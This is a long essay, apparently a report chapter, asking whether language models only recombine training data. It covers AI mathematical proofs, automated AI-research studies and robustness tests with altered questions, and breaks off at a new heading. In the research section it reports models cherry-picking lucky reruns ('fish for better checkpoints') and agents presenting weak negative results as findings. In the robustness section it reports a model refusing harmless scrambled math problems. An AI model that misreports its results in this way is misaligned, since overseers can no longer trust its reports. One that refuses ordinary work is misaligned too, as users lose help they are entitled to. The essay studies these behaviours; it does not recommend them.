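Lovelace was thinking of a machine that follows instructions step by step. Nobody writes such instructions for a language model, so the modern objection is that a model can only recombine, or interpolate between, its training examples. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* describes a result that seems to fit this objection. Geneticists who test thousands of gene variants at once get some false alarms, and they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false alarms among their findings below a chosen level. Statisticians had long assumed that the procedure also works for a common kind of correlated data. Edgar Dobriban of the University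 of Pennsylvania used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to construct a case in which the expected share of false alarms is 10.4% when it should be at most 10%. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had failed after about 20 hours of work by several agents. Dobriban said the solution joined known methods in an unusual way and was in the end "not especially surprising".

### What counts as interpolation?

If a network with one input variable has learned from examples between 0 and 10, it interpolates at 6 and extrapolates at 15. With many variables, interpolation usually means that the new case is a weighted average of training examples. Each of its features must then lie between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the training data.

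Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and that the features vary independently. A new case falls outside the range on a given feature only if its value is the smallest or the largest of the 1,001, so it falls inside with probability 999/1001. For d features the probability is

(999/1001)^d

This is 98% for 10 features, 14% for 1,000 and about two in a billion for 10,000. A small colour photograph contains more than 10,000 numbers. In 2021 Yann LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Jérôme Pesenti used this kind of reasoning to argue that learning in high dimensions almost always amounts to extrapolation. By this definition, even a simple program extrapolates when it recognises a cat in a new photograph.

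The features of real photographs and texts are far from independent, so the calculation gives an exaggerated result. One could instead look for interpolation inside the network, where training has placed similar cases near one another. But similarity there depends on what the network has learnt. If it has learnt an abstract rule, a new case that follows the rule may lie close to the old ones because the network represents what they have in common. Interpolation in this sense is compatible with a good deal of understanding.

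"Recombination" can be defined just as broadly. Every proof consists of familiar symbols and nearly every proof uses earlier theorems, so under a broad definition all mathematicians recombine. The objection is more useful as a testable prediction. If it is right, models should solve problems that yield to published methods or a modest combination of them, and fail on problems that need an idea far from anything published.

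### From forgotten problems to famous ones

The early evidence fit this prediction. In October 2025 the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, went through 700 Erdős problems listed as open and resolved 13, eight by finding an existing solution and five with seemingly new ones. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces someone's argument without acknowledging it.

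On 20 May an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős's from 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős thought this maximum grew only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that it grows substantially faster than that. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model and says it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers said no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

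Much bigger results followed in the autumn. On 8 September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of the agents' originality, though they still had to complete the proof. In November he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,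 released a stronger proof that needs no outside force.

On 6 October OpenAI published results on hundreds of problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and its 719 surviving manuscripts fell into 372 families. The model used about three hours of computing per solution on average.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which one colours a set of objects, and each rule links two objects so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy, because one can try each colour for one object and follow the rules from there. The conjecture states that once a few rules must be broken, no fast method can tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which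 hardly any can (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP). Scott Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Her remark is strong evidence against the modern objection, because she knew the existing constructions as well as anyone.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can find the permanent quickly, because the number of steps must grow faster than any power of the table's size. A few months earlier,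 Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that the result that excited him most was a far weaker one, that the permanent of an n × n table needs on the order of n² log log n steps.

### An idea from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. It implies that a simple formula predicts the number of primes up to any given size very accurately. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof that he had developed with Claude.

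Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials, and Alpöge's proof descends from an argument of that kind by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there can be at most D solutions, but this limit is usually too weak. Stepanov therefore made his polynomial vanish several times over at each solution, as (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. If it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then N × m is at most D, so

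N ≤ D/m

With a degree of 1,000 and 50-fold zeros, there can be no more than 20 solutions.

The trick depends on derivatives, because a polynomial has a repeated zero wherever both it and its derivative are zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to use the trick for ordinary primes. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. They looked at chains of these lifts, in which each lift imitates the repetition of a zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

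The proof can be called a recombination, since Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both in the literature, but number theorists had known both for decades without seeing how to use them this way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview, eight months before the proof, in which Terence Tao explained why mathematicians value the problem so highly. He said a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao could not have adjusted this standard to suit the machine, and the chain of lifts seems to provide at least the new connection.

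Alpöge and Claude share the credit for the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering it towards certain approaches, and does not yet understand the whole proof. He wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because OpenAI used a single prompt for most of the problems, though people still posed the problems and chose the ones worth trying.

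Within mathematics, the autumn's proofs arguably reached the highest of Chen and colleagues' three tiers, revolutionary discovery.

### What a proof checker contributes

Most of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge's ran to 17 million lines. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, long before any person could have read it. Others have since cut it to 300,000 lines, and in one heavily compressed version to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

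During training, automatic checking provides a grader that can run continuously and is very hard to fool. After training, it makes large-scale search worthwhile, because a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent running continuously for about a century. Without a checker, someone would have to read all the failed attempts to find the good one.

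Search alone doesn't explain the results, though. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences, and 10,000 agents could not try a meaningful fraction of them. The models must be good at identifying promising steps. But this ability may have come from the equivalent of years of mathematical practice in which their work was checked, and it may not extend to fields where such practice is impossible.

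In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, Gowers guesses that a model able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem will be capable of "lots of other things". Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector adds that physics depends on experimental results, which reasoning cannot replace, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure tells us little about the model's ability, because no physicist has produced such a theory either.

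Even in mathematics, a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that a concept is worth having. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the mathematics educator, Patel discusses conceptual breakthroughs that take up to a century to verify. For example, Bernhard Riemann set out a geometry of curved spaces in 1854, but its importance to physics became clear only in 1915. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that, before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. He also said that it had failed at other major problems. Models have since solved several of those problems, but that doesn't show that they can pose interesting conjectures.

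### Research with weaker checks

Research on AI itself can show how well these abilities carry over, because some parts of it are scored automatically and others depend on judgement. The best results come from the scored parts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It set eight problems, such as selecting data to train a small model on, and gave each participant, either a model or a human expert, 40 hours on one powerful chip. Participants only decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

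Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on their subject beforehand. This is a serious human baseline, but some tasks had only two experts, and the best of two is not very hard to beat. The frontier models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have risen far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback, and that the test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, which is another part of research taste.

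AI agents given a clear score to improve do not always find new ideas. When Prime Intellect had agents compete on a fixed AI research task without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training down and achieved 15% at equal running time. It also seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

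Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5's notes described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A proof checker would have rejected an equivalent flaw in a mathematical proof, but people had to read the records to discover this one.

Results from the newer models complicate what looks like good evidence for the originality objection. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently been trained on text about SDPO, but neither matched it. Astra came closest with a partial reimplementation, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but dropped it after some bad results. So something other than a lack of ideas was holding the models back. The comparison is also harsh, because SDPO is one of the human ideas that worked. Many human researchers spend months on techniques that fail, and nobody knows how often a human team with the same budget would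 have matched SDPO.

The models did worst when people judged the whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables is given data that no longer resembles its training data. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave it a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

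The agents did all the engineering without help, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses were much like those of the human authors, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly kept it and added caveats to their text. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

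Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced almost all the same problems, so the original software is a less likely explanation. Most people would have got low grades too, so the agents' smaller lapses are stronger evidence against general intelligence than the grades are. A conscientious student with none of the agents' technical skill would have kept to the nine-page limit and used the remaining time and money when the work was still poor.

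Language models also seem weak at choosing research questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with papers that human researchers later published. Where the two did not match, experts judged the proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers, so the unmatched proposals were not simply good ideas that people had overlooked. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave them favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but rated their novelty low.

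Models did worse in the studies with weaker checks, but those studies also used different models. Opus 5.5 did well on tasks that gave quick scores, while the agents that failed at open-ended research ran on older models such as Opus 4.8. On TasteVal, a few months made a large difference. Someone would have to give the same model both kinds of task to tell whether weaker checks or older models explain the worse results.

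### A model that stops at 1911

Hassabis proposed limiting a model's training data to what physicists knew in 1911, then checking whether the model works out general relativity. Epoch AI's experiment follows the same logic with a much smaller discovery. The opportunity for such a test can be brief, since the next models had already been trained on the answer to Epoch AI's.

General relativity is a good choice because much of the material for it was already available. Einstein had suggested in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had published the geometry of curved spaces. Few people would think less of Einstein if a critic called his theory a recombination of the two. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's finished theory gave that figure in November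 1915. A model could check its own theory against the same figure without a new experiment.

Running the test properly would be hard. Later editions of old books contain modern introductions and notes, which would have to be removed. A tester who knows the answer could also give it away by asking the right question, as Clever Hans's questioners did. There is also far less old text than modern text to train on. A team that included researchers at the University of Zurich has trained small models, called Ranke-4B, on historical documents, and the training text for the earliest version stops at 1913. The team built the models to study how people of the time thought and wrote, not to rediscover physics. The training text came to about 80 billion tokens, while current models learn from trillions, so a failure by such a model could be due to its small size or limited training text.

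A success would be hard to dismiss as recombination in any sense that makes it inferior to human thought. A failure would count against AGI as Hassabis defines it, which includes the highest human creativity, but not against ordinary general intelligence, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

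## Do small changes to a question break the reasoning?

A pupil who understands why three boxes of 12 eggs hold 36 eggs can work out how many pencils are in three boxes of 12. If she gets the eggs right and the pencils wrong, her teacher will suspect that she memorised the answer. Researchers test language models in a similar way, by taking problems that a model can solve, changing the names, the wording or some irrelevant detail, and asking again. Such changes make no difference to someone who understands the problem, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on surface patterns in the text.

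The inference assumes that the altered problem is no harder than the original and that people would not show a similar drop. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, "not impossible" means the same as "possible", but readers have trouble with it more often.

### The early evidence, 2023 to 2024

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change an assumption behind it. One is arithmetic in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 15 + 26 makes 42, because 5 and 6 make one nine with two left over. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt, but nearly all the sums in a model's training data are in base 10, and models did much worse in base 9. The scrambled alphabets in the letter-string dispute work the same way.

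Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed that performance also depends heavily on how probable the answer's text is. A model may decode a simple cipher correctly when the hidden message is an ordinary sentence but fail when it is an unlikely string of words, even though the decoding rule is the same.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues introduced a test that adds irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. In an example from *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), the irrelevant remark that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary made Llama 2 answer wrongly.

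The best-known study of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, into templates, so that a program could fill in new names and numbers. They also added clauses that seemed relevant but were not. Here is an invented problem with such a clause:

- **Original:** A baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. How many rolls does she make that day?
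- **Altered:** A baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, six of them with sesame seeds. How many rolls does she make that day?

The answer to both is 54. A model that has learnt to use every number in a problem, which works for most school problems, might subtract the six and answer 48.

Changing the names and numbers in a problem shifted a model's accuracy by up to 15%, and adding one irrelevant clause cut it by up to 65%, according to Kutakh's summary of the results in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% when the problems contained such clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models recognise patterns rather than reason formally.

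### School problems in 2026

Kutakh ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. Its accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.6% when the names and numbers changed. It solved 18 problems only in their original version and five only in their altered version. The effect is tiny, though probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

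Kutakh also had Haiku 4.5 solve the problems by writing programs, which had helped GPT-4 with the letter strings. Programs did not help here. The drops were slightly larger, at 1.4 and 1.7 points, though the differences between the methods could be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 could already do the arithmetic, and a program still computes the wrong thing if the model has misread the problem.

Irrelevant sentences have also lost much of their effect. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways and tested four models on the resulting 4,473 questions. The models were already old or small: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. On a measure that gives more weight to larger changes, irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 89% to 68%. They made almost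 no difference to o4-mini (98% to 97%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (94% to 95%). Rewording and layout changes hardly affected these two models either.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse in Bangla. Adding two irrelevant details to the school problems in *BanglaMATH* (2025) reduced its accuracy by about 20%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems. The model can evidently ignore irrelevant details, but it may do so less reliably in a language with less training text. A person fluent in both languages would presumably not have this problem.

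In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change by having language models retell each problem as a different story with the same numbers and answer. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a rumour. They tested 14 models and settings on these retellings and on retellings of problems that earlier researchers had altered. The table shows the average drop and the drop for GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning.

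| Change to the GSM8K problems | Average drop (points) | GPT-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Mixed changes (GSM-Plus), then a new story | 13.5 | 9.1 |

These drops are partly due to how Singh and colleagues chose the problems. They first gave the retellings to three other models and discarded many that all three solved, because they thought those might be too easy. With the strictest version of this filter, the average loss on the combined changes rose to about 28%. Problems selected because some models fail them will look hard for other models too, whether or not the wording is the cause.

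Some retellings of a problem are also not equivalent. In one, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys four packs of crackers at 25 cents each and some pretzels at a dollar each, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In a version that models often find harder, Priya spends $1,100 on four fruit baskets at 25 cents each and some vegetable baskets at a dollar each, and ends up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer is again 1,088, but if Priya spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets, so a model that reads the question carefully could be marked wrong.

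But the same study contains good evidence of memorisation. Some retellings accidentally changed the numbers, which made the original answer wrong, and models sometimes gave it anyway, which they could not have done by solving the altered problem. When Singh and colleagues applied their method to other kinds of test, accuracy fell by about 5% on one from 2022 and not at all on one from November 2025, which models had had little chance to memorise. If memorisation explains the difference, the score on the original problems was too high, and the score on the altered ones, which is still high for GPT-5, is the better estimate of what the model can do.

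### Competition problems in disguise

School problems are now so easy for the best models that small changes are unlikely to lower their scores much. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. They altered the text of each problem in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they inserted "not not" before adjectives and numbers, swapped words for their opposites and supplied a key, reversed the word order, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text into a grid. A program could undo every change exactly, and they gave the model a decoding rule wherever it needed one.

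Two of the grids follow a winding path. Here is the question "What is 12 plus 30?" written both ways, with dots for spaces:

```
Along the rows      Down and up the columns
W H A T .           W . 1 . 3
2 1 . S I           H S 2 S 0
. P L U S           A I . U .
? . 0 3 .           T . P L ?
```

On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran along the rows and 65% when it ran along the columns. Qwen3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns.

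Averaged over all 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Some open-weight models lost far more, such as Qwen3 (47%) and the small Nemotron-7B (53%). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get round its rules, though they did not test this by removing the filters. Whatever the cause, we can infer little from a refusal about whether the model could have solved the problem.

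The open-weight models' failures are also hard to interpret. All the models did fairly well with double negatives, swapped opposites and similar substitutions. The open-weight models did worse when the order of the text was reversed, and some got nothing right when the words were split into letters. A language model normally reads a common word as a single token, so with a grid of letters it has to assemble words it usually receives whole. This is an auxiliary factor, because it makes the problem harder to read but not necessarily harder to solve. The models also had to finish within about 32,000 tokens, and on one grid task Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right.

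Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they did not ask anyone to do it. Most people would manage it, though separating two interleaved problems letter by letter is tedious, and they might well make a mistake. The strong results are more informative than the weak ones. GPT-5.4 had to decode each problem from a form it had probably seldom seen and then solve it, and it succeeded nearly as often as with plain text. A model that depended on the familiar look of AIME problems should have done much worse.

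Averages can hide large drops on single problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that GPT-5.2 solved an olympiad geometry problem 100% of the time in its original form and 60% after a rewording. On another problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The researchers chose these cases to show that such drops occur, so the figures do not indicate how common the drops are. If each percentage comes from ten attempts, as seems likely from the round numbers, the fall from six successes to three could easily be luck.

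Štefánik and colleagues are running a competition to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it will still solve a problem after such changes. Their best simple method so far is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better methods could help distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one without testing hundreds of variants.

### Distraction by the model's own reasoning

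To separate reasoning from decoding, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and graded only the last. The problems were unrelated, so solving the earlier ones should not have affected how well a model did on the last. All five open-weight models, with between 7 and 120 billion weights, did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were less affected.

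Golikov and colleagues call the effect attention dilution. For each token, a transformer distributes a fixed amount of attention over the text so far, and the more attention a token receives, the more it influences the next step. While the open-weight models worked on the last of four problems, their middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and the reasoning about them. That text presumably took up most of the prompt by then, so it received little attention for its length, but it still took some away from the current problem.

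The measurements don't show that this stray attention caused the mistakes. To test that, someone would have to block it and see whether accuracy recovered. Golikov and colleagues recommend something similar as a remedy, letting a model summarise its progress and clear away the old working before it continues. The harness that condensed long histories for GPT-6 Astra did roughly that. People also find it harder to concentrate on the fourth problem than on the first, though this is usually explained by tiredness.

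### Questions with a false premise

The larger failures in 2026 come from a different kind of change, which makes the question itself defective. For example, a model might be asked how far a cyclist travels in two days if she rides for 30 hours a day at 10 kilometres an hour. Multiplying gives 600 kilometres, but a careful reader would object that a day has only 24 hours.

Golsefid included questions with impossible premises and questions that lacked essential information. The correct response to both was to refuse or to point out the problem. O4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did so for only 7% to 8% of the impossible premises, while Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, did so for 47%. When essential information was missing, all four models did so 92% to 95% of the time.

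The instructions were to give a number as the final answer, which may have discouraged objections. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did object under the same instructions when information was missing. They may check only whether they can compute an answer, which would catch a missing quantity but not an impossible one. The test covered only four older or smaller models, so it does not show how the best ones behave.

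Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They split each of 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into 3 to 13 dependent steps and introduced one disturbance along the way. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original solution and the reasoning was valid. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost under some of the disturbances.

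| Disturbance | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different term for the same thing | 5.2 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Renamed or reused symbols | 5.6 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Sources that contradict each other | 5.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| A false premise | 25.6 | 31.1 | 16.9 |
| A statement that contradicts an earlier step | 51.4 | 57.0 | 42.8 |

Changes of wording and notation again lowered scores only a little. False premises lowered them a great deal, and doing better on ordinary problems did not make models more resistant to them. GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on the undisturbed problems, slightly above GPT-5.5's 94.8%, but it lost more to the false premise than GPT-5.5, which lost 21 points. Errors also tended to persist, and when a disturbance affected more than one step, the models recovered by the end in only 17% of cases.

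Some of these failures may come from obeying instructions. Lyu and colleagues give an example of a false premise in a task that compares gene activity in sick and healthy people. A positive number means that a gene is more active in the sick, but the altered version tells the model to *assume* that negative numbers mean this. The agent follows the instruction and picks the wrong gene. Students accept an exam instruction to assume that there is no air resistance, and a good assistant may likewise follow an odd convention if the user insists on it. The best response would be to point out the conflict and ask which convention to use, or to give both answers. Answers that followed the instruction got no credit, even if the model openly said it was doing so.

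Another kind of change has a similar flaw. Lyu and colleagues removed a necessary piece of information but still required the original answer. In their example, the task is to date fossil wood by its radioactivity, and the altered version omits the radioactivity of living wood. The agent uses 15.0 decays a minute from general knowledge, while the original gave 15.3, and gets 15,200 years instead of 15,400. It should have mentioned that it was guessing, but nobody could have derived the expected answer from the altered question.

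In one case, social pressure leads an agent to abandon a correct answer. The agent calculates that a spacecraft needs about 259 days to reach Mars, because it travels along half of an elliptical orbit. A note then claims that a panel of senior experts uses the time for the full ellipse instead. The note offers no new calculation, but the agent changes its answer to 519 days. Pressure of this kind, together with prompts to leave out the uncertainty of a result, lowered the eight models' scores by 31.5 points on average. The agent had already solved the problem, so it failed by deferring to an unsupported claim rather than by miscalculating.

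None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains in the strongest models of late 2026.

### How people react to altered questions

Such changes can affect people too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults considerably worse at solving problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) draws a comparison with the flanker task, in which a person must respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours. People become slower and less accurate as the distractions increase.

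Children also try to answer flawed questions. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer from the two numbers. They presumably knew that goats have nothing to do with a captain's age, but school had taught them that every problem has an answer and that they could find it by using the numbers. A language model trained on millions of solvable problems could easily have learned the same habit. Golsefid's models nearly always detected missing information, so they did better than these pupils on that point.

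These findings give only a rough idea of how people would score on the tests above, because Kutakh, Golsefid, Singh, Golikov and Lyu did not test people on their altered questions. Lewis and Mitchell did, and found that rewriting stories lowered the scores of both people and GPT-4, while altering alphabets lowered mainly the models' scores. A drop in a model's score can therefore mean that a change made the question harder for people too, or that it made the question harder mainly for models, and it is hard to tell which without human scores.

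### What a smaller drop does to the argument

The best language models can now cope with small changes to a problem, at least when the changes involve names, numbers, wording or irrelevant details in English school problems. Most models in 2024 could not, so Mirzadeh and colleagues' results supported the argument that language models do not understand the problems they solve, since anyone who understands a problem can cope with small changes to it. In Golsefid's test, o4-mini's score fell by only one point, although the distractions were still strong enough to lower GPT-4o mini's by 21.

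The shrinking drop is also evidence against the idea that the original failures came from the kind of system language models are. If that were the cause, later models should have remained just as sensitive to surface details, since nearly all of them are still transformers. The improvement more likely came from better or longer training and more use of chains of thought than from a change in the models' basic nature.

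A critic could reply that developers have trained the newer models on altered problems. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, and a program can generate millions of variants from them. If so, success on these tests is weaker evidence of general ability. But this reply changes the original claim. A model that answers correctly whatever the names, numbers and wording must be responding to the structure that all the versions share. One may still call that structure a pattern, but not a surface one. The critic would now have to predict which other changes should make the model fail.

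Anyone who treated the large drops of 2024 as strong evidence against understanding should treat the small ones as evidence for it. They are not proof, because a calculator also gives the same sum whether it is adding eggs or pencils, without understanding either. A stable answer can also be wrong. Haiku 4.5 gave about 162 for every version of one of Kutakh's problems, when the right answer was 342.

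Questions with false premises now give critics stronger evidence than questions with changed names or irrelevant clauses. They test whether a model checks what it reads, which is a different ability from handling a change of wording, and an important one for a scientist or a doctor. Whether general intelligence requires much of this ability depends on how often ordinary people would object to the same questions if they were also told to produce an answer.

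## Do models apply a rule consistently to longer and recombined cases?

A model may solve a familiar problem with new names and numbers but fail when it has to apply the same rule to longer cases or combine familiar rules in a new way. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of consistency to argue against neural networks. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of human thought systematicity, and held that a theory of the mind should explain why nobody has one ability without the other.

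If the mind works with symbols, it is easy to explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A mind that can build the structure LOVES(John, Mary) already has all the parts of LOVES(Mary, John) and a way of putting them together. A neural network could instead represent each sentence as a single pattern of activity, without representing John, Mary and love separately, and nothing would guarantee that a network with one pattern also had the other. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences. A machine could use the language perfectly by storing a list of all four, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three.

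Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but objected that network theories did not explain why minds always do. That is a fair demand on a theory of the human mind. But a system that reliably handled new combinations would have the ability that general intelligence requires, even if nobody could explain why. The debate about language models therefore depends more on behaviour, specifically on whether a network that has learnt a rule from some cases applies it to others.

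### A network trained to be systematic

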